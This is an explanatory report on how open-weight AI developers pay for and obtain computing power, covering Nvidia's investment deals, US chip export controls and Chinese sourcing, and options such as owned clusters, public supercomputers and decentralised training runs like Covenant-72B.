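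The *Financial Times* said an agreement could come within weeks, but neither company appears to have announced one by early December. Nvidia has used most of these structures in other recent deals.

| Company | Business | What Nvidia pays or has invested | Type of deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groq | Chips for inference | $20 billion | Licence and hiring |
| Enfabrica | Hardware | About $900 million | Licence and hiring |
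| Poolside | Open-weight coding models | $6 billion, plus $1 billion for shares | Licence, hiring and minority stake |
| Hugging Face | Hosting models for download | $12.93 billion | Purchase, agreed in September 2026 |
| Reflection AI | Open-weight models | $800 million so far | Minority stake; further deal under discussion |

If Nvidia supplied more chips or took a larger stake, Reflection would still control its own models but depend more on Nvidia. If Nvidia instead licensed Reflection's technology and hired its staff, Reflection could have too few people left to train a successor to Beam. Such a deal would probably also avoid a long merger review, although the US Justice Department is already investigating whether Nvidia structured the Groq deal to avoid one.

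If Nvidia bought Reflection outright, it would solve Reflection's funding problem, since Nvidia can easily afford the rent, but there would be one fewer independent American developer. Nvidia would then own Reflection, the Nemotron models and, if its purchase of Hugging Face goes through, the website where most developers publish their weights. It would have a strong commercial reason to keep releasing open models, but could optimise them for its own chips first.

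### Is the financing circular?

Critics argue that Nvidia is partly paying for its own sales. Nvidia invests in Reflection, Reflection rents Nvidia chips from SpaceX, and SpaceX buys those chips from Nvidia. The Next Web's *SpaceX lands $6.3bn compute deal with Reflection AI* (2026) describes Nvidia as "on both sides of the trade".

Suppose Nvidia invests $100 million in a startup. The startup spends $70 million of it on computing, the share Nvidia estimates for AI venture funding in general. If half of that spending ultimately pays for Nvidia chips, Nvidia records $35 million of revenue. Investors may see this revenue as evidence of demand, although Nvidia supplied the money. If the startup then fails and its shares become worthless, Nvidia has lost about $74 million, after counting both the chip revenue and the cost of making the chips.

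Nvidia cannot make money simply by funding its own customers. Money eventually has to come from the startup's customers or from other investors. Other investors have provided more than four-fifths of Reflection's funding. Reflection's $1.8 billion annual rent is also tiny compared with Nvidia's revenue, and only part of it pays for chips. Open-weight startups are therefore a minor part of the circular-financing problem.

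The larger concern is Nvidia's support for closed developers, especially OpenAI. Fortune (2026) reports that Nvidia's guarantees could cost it up to $108.5 billion. Up to $105 billion of that is for an Ohio data centre campus that OpenAI will lease, and the other $3.5 billion covers the leases of neoclouds. The $105 billion is a maximum, not an expected loss. The guarantees take effect in stages, with the first due in fiscal 2029, and shrink as OpenAI pays its rent.

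Kress acknowledged on the August call that some people would call this circular financing, but said, "We see it differently." In her view, the AI companies have real customers but are growing faster than their credit allows, so they cannot finance data centres alone. She also argued that the risk is limited because Nvidia's chips suit almost any model and can go to another customer if one fails. Nvidia expects about three-quarters of its business next year to come from customers that have strong credit or are backed by a company that does.

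Nvidia's average time to collect payment rose from 45 to 60 days in the quarter to July, which may mean that weaker customers are already taking longer to pay. The investor Tunguz attributes the rise to buyers who need financing, but Nvidia attributes it to longer payment terms for some large customers with investment-grade credit, which would be less worrying.

Nvidia's commitments continued to grow, reaching $540 billion in November, according to *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026). That figure includes commitments to both suppliers and customers, so it greatly overstates Nvidia's support for AI companies. In August, $279 billion of the commitments was for supplies and manufacturing capacity, mainly memory.

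Kress's argument about moving chips to another customer is convincing if one startup fails while chips are scarce. A neocloud whose tenant failed during the shortage of spring 2026 could probably have rented the chips to someone else almost immediately. The argument is less convincing if investors lose confidence in AI companies generally. Many customers would then give up chips at once, rents would fall, and Nvidia would owe money on its guarantees just as its sales declined. Nvidia might also cut its support for open-weight startups, many of which would have few other ways to pay for a cluster.

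## How do Chinese developers get computing power under export controls?

An American startup can usually rent Nvidia's best chips if it can pay for them. A Chinese developer may also need the US government's permission, which it is unlikely to get for the newest chips. Chinese developers therefore combine several sources: chips they bought before the US tightened its rules, Chinese-made chips, cloud services run by their parent companies or investors, data centres abroad and, according to US officials, smuggled hardware.

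### What the United States restricts

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. As of December 2026, the United States restricts chip sales and, since November, large rentals of computing time abroad, but it does not restrict the publication of model weights.

| Activity | Early 2025 | December 2026 |
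|---|---|---|
| Selling GB300-class chips to Chinese companies | BIS presumes refusal | BIS presumes refusal |
| Selling H200-class chips to China | BIS presumes refusal | BIS decides case by case |
| Renting many advanced chips abroad to Chinese companies | Mostly no licence needed | Licence needed |
| Publishing model weights | No licence needed | No licence needed |

*Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) relaxed US export policy on the H200, an Nvidia chip from 2024. To qualify, a chip must have a "total processing performance" (TPP) below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. TPP is the chip's peak speed in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. The H200 qualifies, with a TPP of about 15,800 and memory bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes a second. The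 GB300's TPP is at least 36,000, which is over the limit.

The exporter must also show that the sale won't delay orders from US customers and that shipments of the chip to China won't exceed half of those to US customers. An independent US laboratory must test the chips, and the application must list any remote users based in China.

BIS still presumes that it will refuse licences to ship H200 chips to China from a third country, as Covington's *U.S. Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) points out. A chip made in Taiwan therefore has to go through the United States first, where it incurs a 25 per cent tariff. According to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, the tariff implements President Trump's plan to allow the sales in return for a quarter of the revenue.

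The Chinese government may also object. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, said China was "rejecting" the H200 (Roy, 2026, *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US*). China has its own import controls, so a developer with an American licence may still be unable to bring in the chips.

### The new rule on renting

For years, the controls applied to the chips rather than the people using them, so a Malaysian company could buy Nvidia chips, install them in Malaysia and let a Chinese developer use them over the internet.

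In November 2026, BIS restricted this practice with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026). Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre abroad if they know it will provide a "significant volume" of computing to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. The threshold is 12 million TPP in one data centre or a group of linked ones, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). It takes about 760 H200s, or at most 333 B300s, to reach that threshold.

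Pretraining a model the size of Kimi K3.1 Pro could take about 13 million GPU-hours, by the earlier estimate, or four and a half years on 333 B300s. A Chinese developer could stay under the limit by renting small groups of chips from several unconnected data centres. This would work for inference but not for pretraining.

Data centres that already provide this much computing to Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products or videos for users. It also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the recipient is an American company or its subsidiary.

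One remaining gap in the controls is that Chinese companies can legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad, according to the SemiAnalysis article *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026). The Remote Access Security Act would give the Commerce Department explicit authority over cloud access. The House of Representatives passed it 369 to 22 in January, but the Senate had not acted on it by mid-November.

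### Why the rules don't cover open weights

The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025, would have created a worldwide licensing system for chips and restricted exports of some powerful closed models' weights. It exempted weights that developers had already published. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and the November 2026 rule formally removed most of it, including the control on weights.

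American policy could still change. Mozilla reports that Washington debated a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. According to FutureSearch, China has drafted an export-control list that covers the weights of top models, so it may restrict weights before the United States does. DeepSeek has nevertheless said it will not become a closed developer.

### Chips from before the rules tightened

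The best evidence for this source of computing power comes from the developers' own technical reports. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 of Nvidia's H800 chips, according to its December 2024 report. The H800 is a version of the H100 with slower links between chips, which Nvidia designed for China and could sell there until the United States tightened its rules in October 2023. Moonshot also used H800s to train Kimi K2, released in July 2025, according to its technical report.

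DeepSeek used these chips efficiently. V3 has 37 billion active parameters and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the earlier formula gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Pretraining took 2.66 million GPU-hours, which means each chip averaged about 343 trillion useful operations a second. Arcee's B300s averaged 227 trillion while training Trinity Large, although their peak speed is more than twice that of DeepSeek's chips. But Arcee had hardware trouble, trained a model with fewer active parameters, and used 16-bit arithmetic, while DeepSeek often used 8-bit.

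DeepSeek put the cost of the full training run at $5.6 million, assuming a rental price of $2 per GPU-hour. The figure excludes earlier research and experiments.

The company's engineers say some of the savings were a response to the H800's slow links. V3's router sends each token to experts on no more than four servers, which reduces traffic between servers, and DeepSeek wrote software that performs calculations while data is in transit. The 8-bit arithmetic would help any developer, as would a compressed form of attention that reduces the data the model has to keep during a long conversation.

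Much less is public about recent models. The chips used to train DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash and Moonshot's Kimi K3 are unconfirmed. DIGITIMES's *Kimi K3 surge traces to Moonshot AI's GTC roadmap* (2026) attributes K3's success to months of work on its architecture and training methods, which Moonshot's chief executive, Zhilin Yang, had described at an Nvidia conference in March. The article doesn't establish how much of that work was a response to export controls.

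Older chips could in principle have trained a model as large as K3.1 Pro. If 10,000 H800s worked as fast as DeepSeek's, they could pretrain a model with 104 billion active parameters on 17 trillion tokens in about five weeks. It isn't clear that Moonshot has that many H800s, and reinforcement learning would take more time. Still, a strong Chinese model is not in itself evidence that its developer used smuggled chips.

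### Huawei and other Chinese chips

Chinese chips have a larger confirmed role in running models than in training them. DeepSeek uses Huawei's chips for inference and reportedly plans to train V5 on them in 2027. A Huawei-led team has already used Huawei's chips for post-training.

Z.ai has a particularly strong reason to use Chinese hardware. In January 2025, the United States put the company on its Entity List, so suppliers need a licence to send it American technology. A year later, Z.ai announced that it had trained an image model, GLM-Image, entirely on Huawei chips. That doesn't mean it trained its main language model, GLM-5.3, on Huawei chips alone.

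Alibaba's subsidiary T-Head designs AI chips, which gives Alibaba another possible source of computing power for its Qwen models. The main chips behind Xiaomi's MiMo models are unconfirmed. Xiaomi can pay for computing power with money from its phone and car businesses, just as Meta uses money from its other businesses.

The United States also tries to limit the supply of Chinese-designed chips. *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025), issued in January 2025, requires chip factories to treat certain advanced chips as restricted AI chips unless they can show that the chips are not. The November 2026 rule gives Chinese designers fewer ways to show this. It probably affects Huawei less than companies that use foreign factories, because Huawei relies mainly on Chinese ones.

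### A cloud company as investor

Alibaba invested about $800 million in Moonshot in the year to March 2024 for roughly 36 per cent of the company, reportedly paying partly in cloud credits. Alibaba was an early investor in Z.ai too, as was Tencent, which also runs a large cloud business.

A credit lets the startup use the investor's computers without paying cash. Suppose a cloud company invests $100 million, half of it in credits, and rents out its GPUs for $2 an hour each. The startup gets $50 million in cash and 25 million GPU-hours. If the GPUs would otherwise have been idle, the credits cost the cloud company little more than electricity. If it could have rented them to someone else, it gives up nearly $50 million in rental income.

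Alibaba's relationship with Moonshot resembles the American deals in which a supplier is also a shareholder and a competitor. Alibaba may profit from Moonshot's growth, but its own Qwen models compete with Moonshot's. SpaceX similarly rents chips to Reflection while training Grok. Nvidia differs because it mainly sells chips and can direct more of them to a startup it supports, while Alibaba has to divide a limited supply of advanced chips among Qwen, its cloud customers and the startups it invests in.

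Alibaba also cannot avoid the new rule by putting its chips abroad, because the rule applies to data centres that serve any company headquartered in China. American cloud companies don't face that limit when they serve American startups.

### Renting chips abroad

People in the data centre industry told the business magazine Caijing, for its article *中国公司使用东南亚算力风险正在抬升*, that many Chinese companies "train abroad, run at home". They rent advanced chips in Southeast Asia for training and use data centres in China for inference, which is less demanding. Contracted data centre capacity in Johor, Malaysia, rose from less than 400 megawatts at the end of 2023 to more than 2.3 gigawatts, though not all of that is for AI or for Chinese customers.

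In August, Caijing described most of this renting as legal, with exceptions such as renting by a company on the Entity List or using a shell company to hide the real customer. The November rule is stricter about some past rentals, but Morrison Foerster calls several of the rule's legal claims "contestable".

There is considerable evidence that large Chinese companies use this route. A *Wall Street Journal* investigation, summarised by Parekh, found that Malaysian data centres had become a key source of Nvidia computing for China's leading AI companies. The *New York Times* found that at least 29 of 85 large data centres in four Southeast Asian countries had part-Chinese owners or Chinese customers such as Alibaba, according to *US Money and Nvidia Chips Built China's AI Hub in Southeast Asia* (Faisal, 2026).

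Singapore company filings also show that an Alibaba subsidiary provided financing to Speedmatrix, a Malaysian company linked to the Singapore cloud company Megaspeed, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026). Megaspeed has been suspected of helping Chinese customers get restricted chips, but denies diverting any to China. The financing alone doesn't show that Alibaba trained Qwen on those chips or broke any rule.

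The accusations against Moonshot are more specific. In July 2026, Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House's science and technology office, wrote that Moonshot had "acquired GB300-equipped servers and has accessed GB300s in Thailand", as quoted in *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026). He thought the company had probably used them for training and said it had broken US export rules. Buying the servers without a licence would have broken the rules, but renting chips in Thailand could have been legal at the time. Nvidia's chief executive disagreed with the accusation, according to *White House* (Stan, 2026).

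After K3's release, BIS began to examine how Chinese developers legally rent Nvidia chips abroad, according to *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026). By early November, Nvidia had told overseas cloud partners to meet a 51 per cent quota for non-Chinese customers, according to *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026).

Chinese companies then tried to reserve foreign capacity before the government acted. Once it did, the effects spread beyond Chinese customers. Nvidia reportedly told manufacturers to stop sending AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries. Some data centres with Chinese tenants tried to sell their chips, and banks paused loans for related projects, according to Nanos and colleagues.

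### The evidence for smuggling

Nanos and colleagues estimate that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have ended up in China. If each chip accounts for 1.5 to 2 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and the rest of the server, that would be 750,000 to 1 million chips. By comparison, Anthropic rents about 325,000 GPUs from SpaceX.

Part of their evidence comes from trade statistics. China reports importing Taiwanese servers worth 75 times what Taiwan reports sending there. Much of the difference could be innocent, because China records where a product was made, while Taiwan records where it ships the product. If a Taiwanese server reaches China through Malaysia, Taiwan counts it as an export to Malaysia. The category also includes ordinary servers that need no licence.

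The servers' price is stronger evidence. Those arriving through Malaysia and Indonesia cost an average of $350,000 to $450,000 each, far more than most ordinary servers. Nanos and colleagues put the value of suspicious shipments in 2026 at $11 billion or more. At $400,000 per eight-GPU server, that would be about 220,000 GPUs. The rest of their estimate depends on private data and other routes, including re-exports from the United States.

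In March 2026, US prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro and two others with conspiring to divert servers to China through a company in Southeast Asia. Prosecutors say the company bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025 and diverted a substantial portion. No court had convicted the defendants by mid-November.

These cases suggest that smuggling is widespread, but they don't show which chips trained which models. Reports about individual developers are harder to verify. In December 2025, The Information reported that DeepSeek was using smuggled Blackwell chips. Nvidia said it had seen no evidence of this and called it far-fetched.

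Bloomberg later reported on documents in which Moonshot agreed to rent 32 B300 servers inside China (Stan, 2026, *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China*). Moonshot disputes the documents. At eight chips per server, the deal would cover 256 GPUs, which would need almost six years to complete the 13 million GPU-hours estimated for K3.1 Pro. Even if the documents are accurate, those servers could not have been Moonshot's main training cluster.

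| Developer | Documented | Reported or alleged | Denied or unconfirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | H800s for V3; Huawei for inference | Smuggled Blackwell chips | Nvidia doubts the smuggling report; V4.1-Flash's training chips unconfirmed |
| Moonshot | H800s for Kimi K2 | GB300s bought and rented in Thailand; B300s rented in China | Moonshot disputes the B300 documents; K3's training chips unconfirmed |
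| Z.ai | Huawei for GLM-Image | – | GLM-5.3's training chips unconfirmed |
| Alibaba | Own cloud; subsidiary financed Speedmatrix | Customer of data centres in Southeast Asia | Qwen4's training chips unconfirmed |
| Xiaomi | – | – | MiMo's training chips unconfirmed |

### More money than chips

DeepSeek recently raised about $16 billion, according to FutureSearch. That is roughly three and a half times Reflection's total funding and enough to pay Reflection's rent at SpaceX for almost nine years. Moonshot's $2 billion round in May and its planned share sale are smaller but would also pay for a large cluster.

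A Chinese developer can't use that money the way Reflection can. DeepSeek could spend it on Huawei chips, data centres in China or researchers, but it would need a licence to rent thousands of GB300s in Malaysia. It may also have to pay more for the same hardware. Downing reports that black-market prices for B300 racks reached $2.8 million in November. Extra funding can raise these prices if several developers compete for a fixed supply of smuggled chips.

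Poolside lost its cluster because it couldn't raise $2 billion in time, although the chips were available. DeepSeek seems to have the opposite problem.

### Have the controls slowed Chinese developers?

Xiang Ligang, who heads a Chinese technology industry association, told the state newspaper Global Times that China has found its own way to build good models and has shown that training them doesn't require Nvidia chips (Tao, 2026, *Nvidia’s $6b open-weight push highlights China’s AI pressure*). V3 and Kimi K2 are poor evidence for this claim because their developers trained both on Nvidia chips. GLM-Image is better evidence, but it is an image model rather than a frontier language model.

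DeepSeek's difficulty in buying chips is consistent with the view that export controls have slowed Chinese developers. Any slowdown is hard to measure, though, because nobody can observe how good Chinese models would be without the controls. Epoch AI puts the average gap between the best open and closed models at about four months, according to Mozilla. A lack of chips could explain some of that gap, but the leading American laboratories also have more money and started earlier.

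A shortage can also encourage efficiency. DeepSeek's work on the H800's slow links is the clearest example, since the export rules created that problem. But efficient methods don't make up for a lack of chips for long if rivals can copy them and use them on larger clusters. Chen Jing, another analyst whom Tao quotes, expects well-funded American companies to erode China's lead by borrowing the methods that Chinese developers have published.

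Another possible reason for K3's apparent efficiency is distillation, or training a model on another model's outputs. Kratsios also accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on a large scale, according to *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* (Chow, 2026). If he is right, Moonshot benefited from computing that Anthropic had paid for, and K3's own training costs would understate the computing behind its abilities.

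The controls may have had more effect on Chinese developers' ability to serve users. Moonshot paused new sign-ups after K3's launch. In August, DeepSeek raised its prices for output tokens to between 2.3 and 4.6 times their previous level, the first increase in an open model's list price that Mozilla recorded. Both moves are consistent with the companies having too few chips for their customers. But chips were scarce everywhere in 2026, and Google, which faces no export controls, also had to rent some from SpaceX.

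Because American hosts can also serve K3, the shortage limits Moonshot's revenue more than it limits access to the model. Training is harder to outsource, and the November rule applies to the large foreign clusters that Chinese developers use for it. They released their 2026 models before the rule could have had much effect. DeepSeek's V5 could be an early test of whether Huawei's chips can replace those clusters.

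## Can a capable open model be built without a large cloud contract?

A developer can train a capable open model without a contract like Reflection's, but models built in other ways still trail the best Chinese ones. Some developers have rented a cluster for a single run, built their own data centres, or used public, donated or pooled machines. Others skip pretraining and start from someone else's published weights. All of these approaches can be compared with Arcee's Trinity Large, whose pretraining took about 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP and 1.62 million GPU-hours on B300 chips, by the earlier estimate.

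### One run on a small budget

Arcee began by post-training other companies' open models for customers such as SK Telecom. As it won more business, it wanted to stop relying on those models, partly because some customers were wary of Chinese ones, according to Data Phoenix. Its chief executive, Mark McQuade, told VentureBeat that Western companies had "stopped open sourcing these models", so Arcee decided to pretrain its own.

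The $20 million project used nearly half of the money Arcee had raised, which VentureBeat puts at just under $50 million. An earlier VentureBeat article gives a total of $29.5 million, which would make the share about two-thirds. Arcee still rented its chips, on clusters managed by the startup Prime Intellect, but for months rather than years, and the whole project cost as much as four days of Reflection's rent at SpaceX.

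The tight schedule affected the model's design. To speed up training, Sirovatka and colleagues had Trinity Large activate four large experts per token, whereas Arcee's smaller models activate eight small ones. They also built the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, before all the multilingual data was ready. As a result, the tokenizer handles Chinese, Japanese and Korean less efficiently than DeepSeek's does.

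Arcee could afford some experiments only on its smallest model, Trinity Nano. It wanted its models to find facts in inputs of 128,000 tokens. Nano scored 0.38 on a test of this ability after training on sequences of that length, and 0.548 after training on sequences twice as long. Arcee couldn't afford to train Trinity Mini on the longer sequences, but Mini did well without them.

Trinity Large performed respectably against other open-weight models. Data Phoenix reports that it matched or slightly beat Meta's Llama on coding, mathematics and reasoning, while VentureBeat reports that OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b did better on some reasoning and mathematics tests. Arcee later released Trinity-Large-Thinking, a reasoning version built to compete with Anthropic's Claude Opus on agent tasks, according to The Decoder.

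A small budget makes it hard to repeat or enlarge the run. Pretraining a model the size of Kimi K3.1 Pro would cost about $141 million by the earlier estimate, nearly three times what Arcee had raised in total. If its first run had failed, Arcee would have had little money left for another.

### Owning the data centre

Meta pays for its own data centres out of its advertising profits, so no supplier can end its lease. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) recount in *Agora* that Meta trained Llama 3 405B, a 2024 open-weight model, on 16,384 H100s. That cluster could supply about 21 million GPU-hours in 54 days, 13 times as many as Trinity Large's pretraining took, though H100s are slower than the chips used for Trinity Large. Renting those hours at the April 2026 price of a one-year H100 contract would cost roughly $45 million to $57 million.

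An organization that owns its hardware has to deal with breakdowns itself. The Llama 3 run had 419 unexpected interruptions over a 54-day period, about one every three hours, mostly because of faults in the GPUs or their memory. Meta needed spare machines, frequent backups and software that could restart the run automatically.

Mistral doesn't have Meta's profits and has borrowed to build data centres. Borrowing can make sense because owning a cluster can cost less than renting one. Suppose the $600 million cluster from the earlier example has 10,000 chips, bought for $60,000 each including networking and installed in a leased building. The owner puts in $120 million, then pays about $20 million a month for three years in loan instalments and running costs. Spreading the $120 million over the same period brings the total to about $23 million a month. Renting 10,000 chips would cost about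 $80 million a month at $11 per GPU-hour, or $36.5 million at $5.

The owner also keeps the chips after repaying the loan, though they will be worth much less by then. But the owner cannot return them if its model fails or rental prices collapse, whereas Reflection can leave SpaceX on 90 days' notice. Mistral would have to use the cluster itself or find tenants. It also needs a down payment, which could come from the €3 billion it recently raised from investors.

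Meta and Amazon own their chips, but their open models, Muse Spark Open and Ergo, still trail the best Chinese ones. A company that owns its chips is also free to stop publishing weights, as Meta did for part of 2026.

### Public supercomputers

Governments have long paid for supercomputers that scientists share. In 2022, the BigScience Workshop used one of them, France's Jean Zay, to train BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters. Its contributors came from 66 countries and 250 organisations, according to Linåker and colleagues, and Hugging Face coordinated the work.

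Switzerland has since gone further. A public consortium trained a national model, Apertus, on public supercomputers and released the weights, data and training code, as Mozilla notes. The larger version of Apertus has 70 billion parameters, all of them active, and trained on 15 trillion tokens:

6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion ≈ 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Training Apertus took nearly five times as much compute as training Trinity Large, which would be about 7.7 million GPU-hours at the speed Arcee got from its B300s. A public machine can therefore supply more computing power than a startup's whole budget would buy. However, Apertus needs over five times as much computation per token as Trinity Large because it doesn't use a mixture of experts, so the extra compute doesn't translate directly into a better model.

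The US National AI Research Resource and Europe's EuroHPC are broader programmes. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) gives both as examples of publicly funded computing that many researchers can use. Researchers typically apply for a fixed number of hours, which suits experiments better than pretraining. A grant of 100,000 GPU-hours, for example, would cover only 6 per cent of Trinity Large's pretraining, even on equally fast chips. Researchers may also have to wait in a queue and use their hours in pieces, which makes one long run difficult.

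Larger runs on shared machines are becoming possible. *Training a 1T-Parameter MoE on EU public infrastructure with PyTorch and TorchTitan* (Simpson, 2026) describes pretraining a mixture-of-experts model with about 1 trillion parameters on public European systems. Many people had thought this unfeasible because of the model's design and the links between the machines. The team used TorchTitan, the same free program that Arcee adapted. However, the model's total parameter count doesn't show how much compute the run used.

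### Donors and a state-backed laboratory

Marin, an open research project, got its computing power as a gift from the family foundation of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) announced the run in September, with pretraining due to finish on 1 December. The model has 23 billion active parameters and is planned to train on 18 trillion tokens of text, so it would need about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, nearly twice as much as Trinity Large. At Arcee's speed, the run would take 3 million GPU-hours and cost $17 million to $33 million at the two rental prices used earlier.

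Anyone can follow Marin's training live, and the team publicly predicted the finished model's score on a standard test. A company with competitors would find it harder to be so open. But Marin relied on a single donor, who runs the company that makes most of the chips other developers rent.

The United Arab Emirates instead supports a permanent laboratory, the Institute of Foundation Models, which opened in May 2025 as part of the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi. In December, the institute's technical report *K2-V2* (2025) described a model that outperformed Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B and approached the much larger Qwen3-235B. The institute then built a reasoning model, K2 Think V2, on K2-V2 and announced it with the Abu Dhabi technology group G42 and the American chip company Cerebras, according to Channel Post MEA's *MBZUAI Launches K2 Think V2*.

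In September 2026, the institute released K2 Horizon, a set of six models with 0.9 billion to 375 billion parameters. The launch statement from MBZUAI (2026) calls it the largest fully open release in history and says that every model comes with its weights, code and training data. But the flagship's model card, *K2 Horizon 375B A23B FP8*, says that only the final weights are out and that the data and training code "will be released".

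The launch statement gives no GPU-hour figure for the flagship, but the model activates 23 billion parameters per token, the same number as Marin's model and Reflection's Beam. Pretraining each of them on the same amount of text would therefore take about the same compute. Reflection, the commercial developer, has an advantage after pretraining. Beam's reinforcement learning took up to 7 million GPU-hours, more than twice the estimate for all of Marin's pretraining.

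K2 Horizon's results are mixed. The institute says the flagship matches or beats open models up to 2.6 times its size on agent tasks. But the card for a smaller model, *K2 Horizon 32B GGUF*, shows an early version scoring 36.6 on a test of command-line tasks, compared with 79.8 for Alibaba's slightly smaller Qwen3.8-27B. The two were much closer on graduate-level science questions, at 82.3 and 90.5. Command-line skills depend heavily on reinforcement learning, so having had less of that training could explain part of K2 Horizon's gap, though the institute's data and methods could also be responsible.

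### How to train over the internet

Decentralised training combines computers in many places to avoid needing a large cluster. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, reserve the term for projects in which a community contributes the machines and no central company controls them. They call it distributed training when one company links several of its own data centres.

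Ordinary training doesn't work over home internet connections because the computers have to exchange updates after every step. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates that, for a model the size of DeepSeek V3, exchanging a single update would take about eight days at a typical upload speed of 60 megabits a second. With about 235,000 updates, training would take some 5,000 years.

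Low-communication methods let each computer, or group of computers, train alone for many steps before it contacts the others. The best known is DiLoCo, from 2023. Covenant-72B, the largest completed run of this kind among those described here, used a variant called SparseLoCo. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, describe how each round worked:

1. Every worker starts with the same copy of the model.
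2. Each worker trains its copy on its own share of the text for 30 steps.
3. It subtracts its new weights from the old ones to get one combined update.
4. It compresses the update by keeping only the 64 largest values in each block of 4,096 and rounding each to 2 bits. It saves what it left out and adds most of that to the next round's update.
5. The workers download one another's updates, average them and apply the result, so all the copies match again.

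Each value that a worker sends takes 2 bits, plus 12 bits to show its position in the block. An uncompressed value takes 32 bits, so the saving is:

(4,096 × 32) ÷ (64 × 14) ≈ 146

That reduces an update to the 72-billion-parameter model from 288 gigabytes to about 2. Since the workers exchange updates only once every 30 steps, they send about 4,400 times less data than if they sent full updates after every step. Each round had 20 minutes of training and about 70 seconds of communication, so the chips were training nearly 95 per cent of the time.

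These methods use compute less efficiently because the copies drift apart between exchanges, and averaging them is less effective than updating one model continuously. Epoch AI reports that going from one worker to eight has the same effect on quality as losing about a third of the compute. It estimates that 10,000 workers might need six times as much compute as a single cluster. *SPICE* (2026), based partly on work done on Jean Zay, offers a partial remedy. It reports better results when each worker sends fewer values to more of the others.

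Strangers can also send bad updates, by accident or on purpose. Covenant-72B used a program that tested whether a worker's update improved the model's predictions, especially on the text assigned to that worker. It rejected suspicious updates and rewarded workers for useful ones through a blockchain called Bittensor.

### What the largest runs have produced

In Covenant-72B, every worker had to hold the whole model, which required a server with at least eight B200s. The run used updates from an average of 16.9 workers at a time, which amounts to at least 135 GPUs. In *Orion-100B*, Cruz puts the cost of such a server at about $50 an hour and objects that "almost no one can join".

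The alternative is to split the model itself, so that each computer holds only a few layers and passes its results to the next. A contributor then needs only one GPU, but the computers have to communicate constantly. Avraham and colleagues compressed the data sent between computers about a hundredfold to train Pluralis-8B in 2026. Over 40 days, 330 machines took part, most with consumer graphics cards, and machines joined or left more than 1,200 times. The system was 63 per cent as efficient as a cluster of H100s, and the model came close to the quality of one trained centrally.

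Cruz's team tried the same approach at a larger scale with Orion-100B. The team used 48 A100s, an older Nvidia chip, in five American data centres, and training ran at about 65 per cent of the speed of a normal cluster. They stopped after two days to save money. Training processed 9,000 tokens a second, so it would take almost four years to get through the 1.1 trillion tokens used for Covenant-72B.

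Splitting the model lowers the cost of joining a training run, but may not lower the run's total cost. Cruz points out that 16 A100s, enough for one copy of Orion, cost only $20 an hour. A Covenant server with eight B200s costs $50 an hour, 2.5 times as much, but has about 3.6 times the peak speed.

The table compares the largest recent runs, including Consilience 40B, which Nous Research's *The Next Phase of Psyche* described as the largest of its kind at the time. The compute figures are based on six operations per parameter per token.

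| Run | Year | Parameters | Training tokens | Compute relative to Trinity Large | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consilience 40B | 2025 | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 22% | Near chance on MMLU, a general-knowledge test |
| Covenant-72B | 2026 | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 36% | About level with Llama 2 70B |
| Orion-100B | 2026 | 100 billion | 1.1 billion | 0.05% | Stopped after two days |
| Pluralis-8B | 2026 | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 2% | Close to a centrally trained version |

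Covenant-72B is the most capable of these, but its quality is modest. It scored 67.1 per cent on MMLU, compared with 65.6 per cent for Meta's Llama 2 70B, and did worse than Llama 2 on some other tests. Import AI's *ImportAI 449* (2026) points out that Meta released Llama 2 in 2023. The comparison is favourable to the method because Covenant-72B trained on about half as many tokens, but users in 2026 had much better open models available.

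Training was at least cheap. Judging by the published batch sizes and round times, it took roughly 80 days and 260,000 GPU-hours. At $50 per server per hour, that would cost about $1.6 million, not counting the servers whose updates the project rejected.

### Could volunteers reach the frontier?

In December 2025, Epoch AI found that the largest decentralised training runs used about a thousand times less compute than the largest closed models. The compute used in decentralised runs had been growing about 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold for frontier runs, so decentralised runs would catch up in about five and a half years if both trends continued. Epoch AI considers it unlikely that volunteers will catch up this decade, because they would have to gather a very large number of chips.

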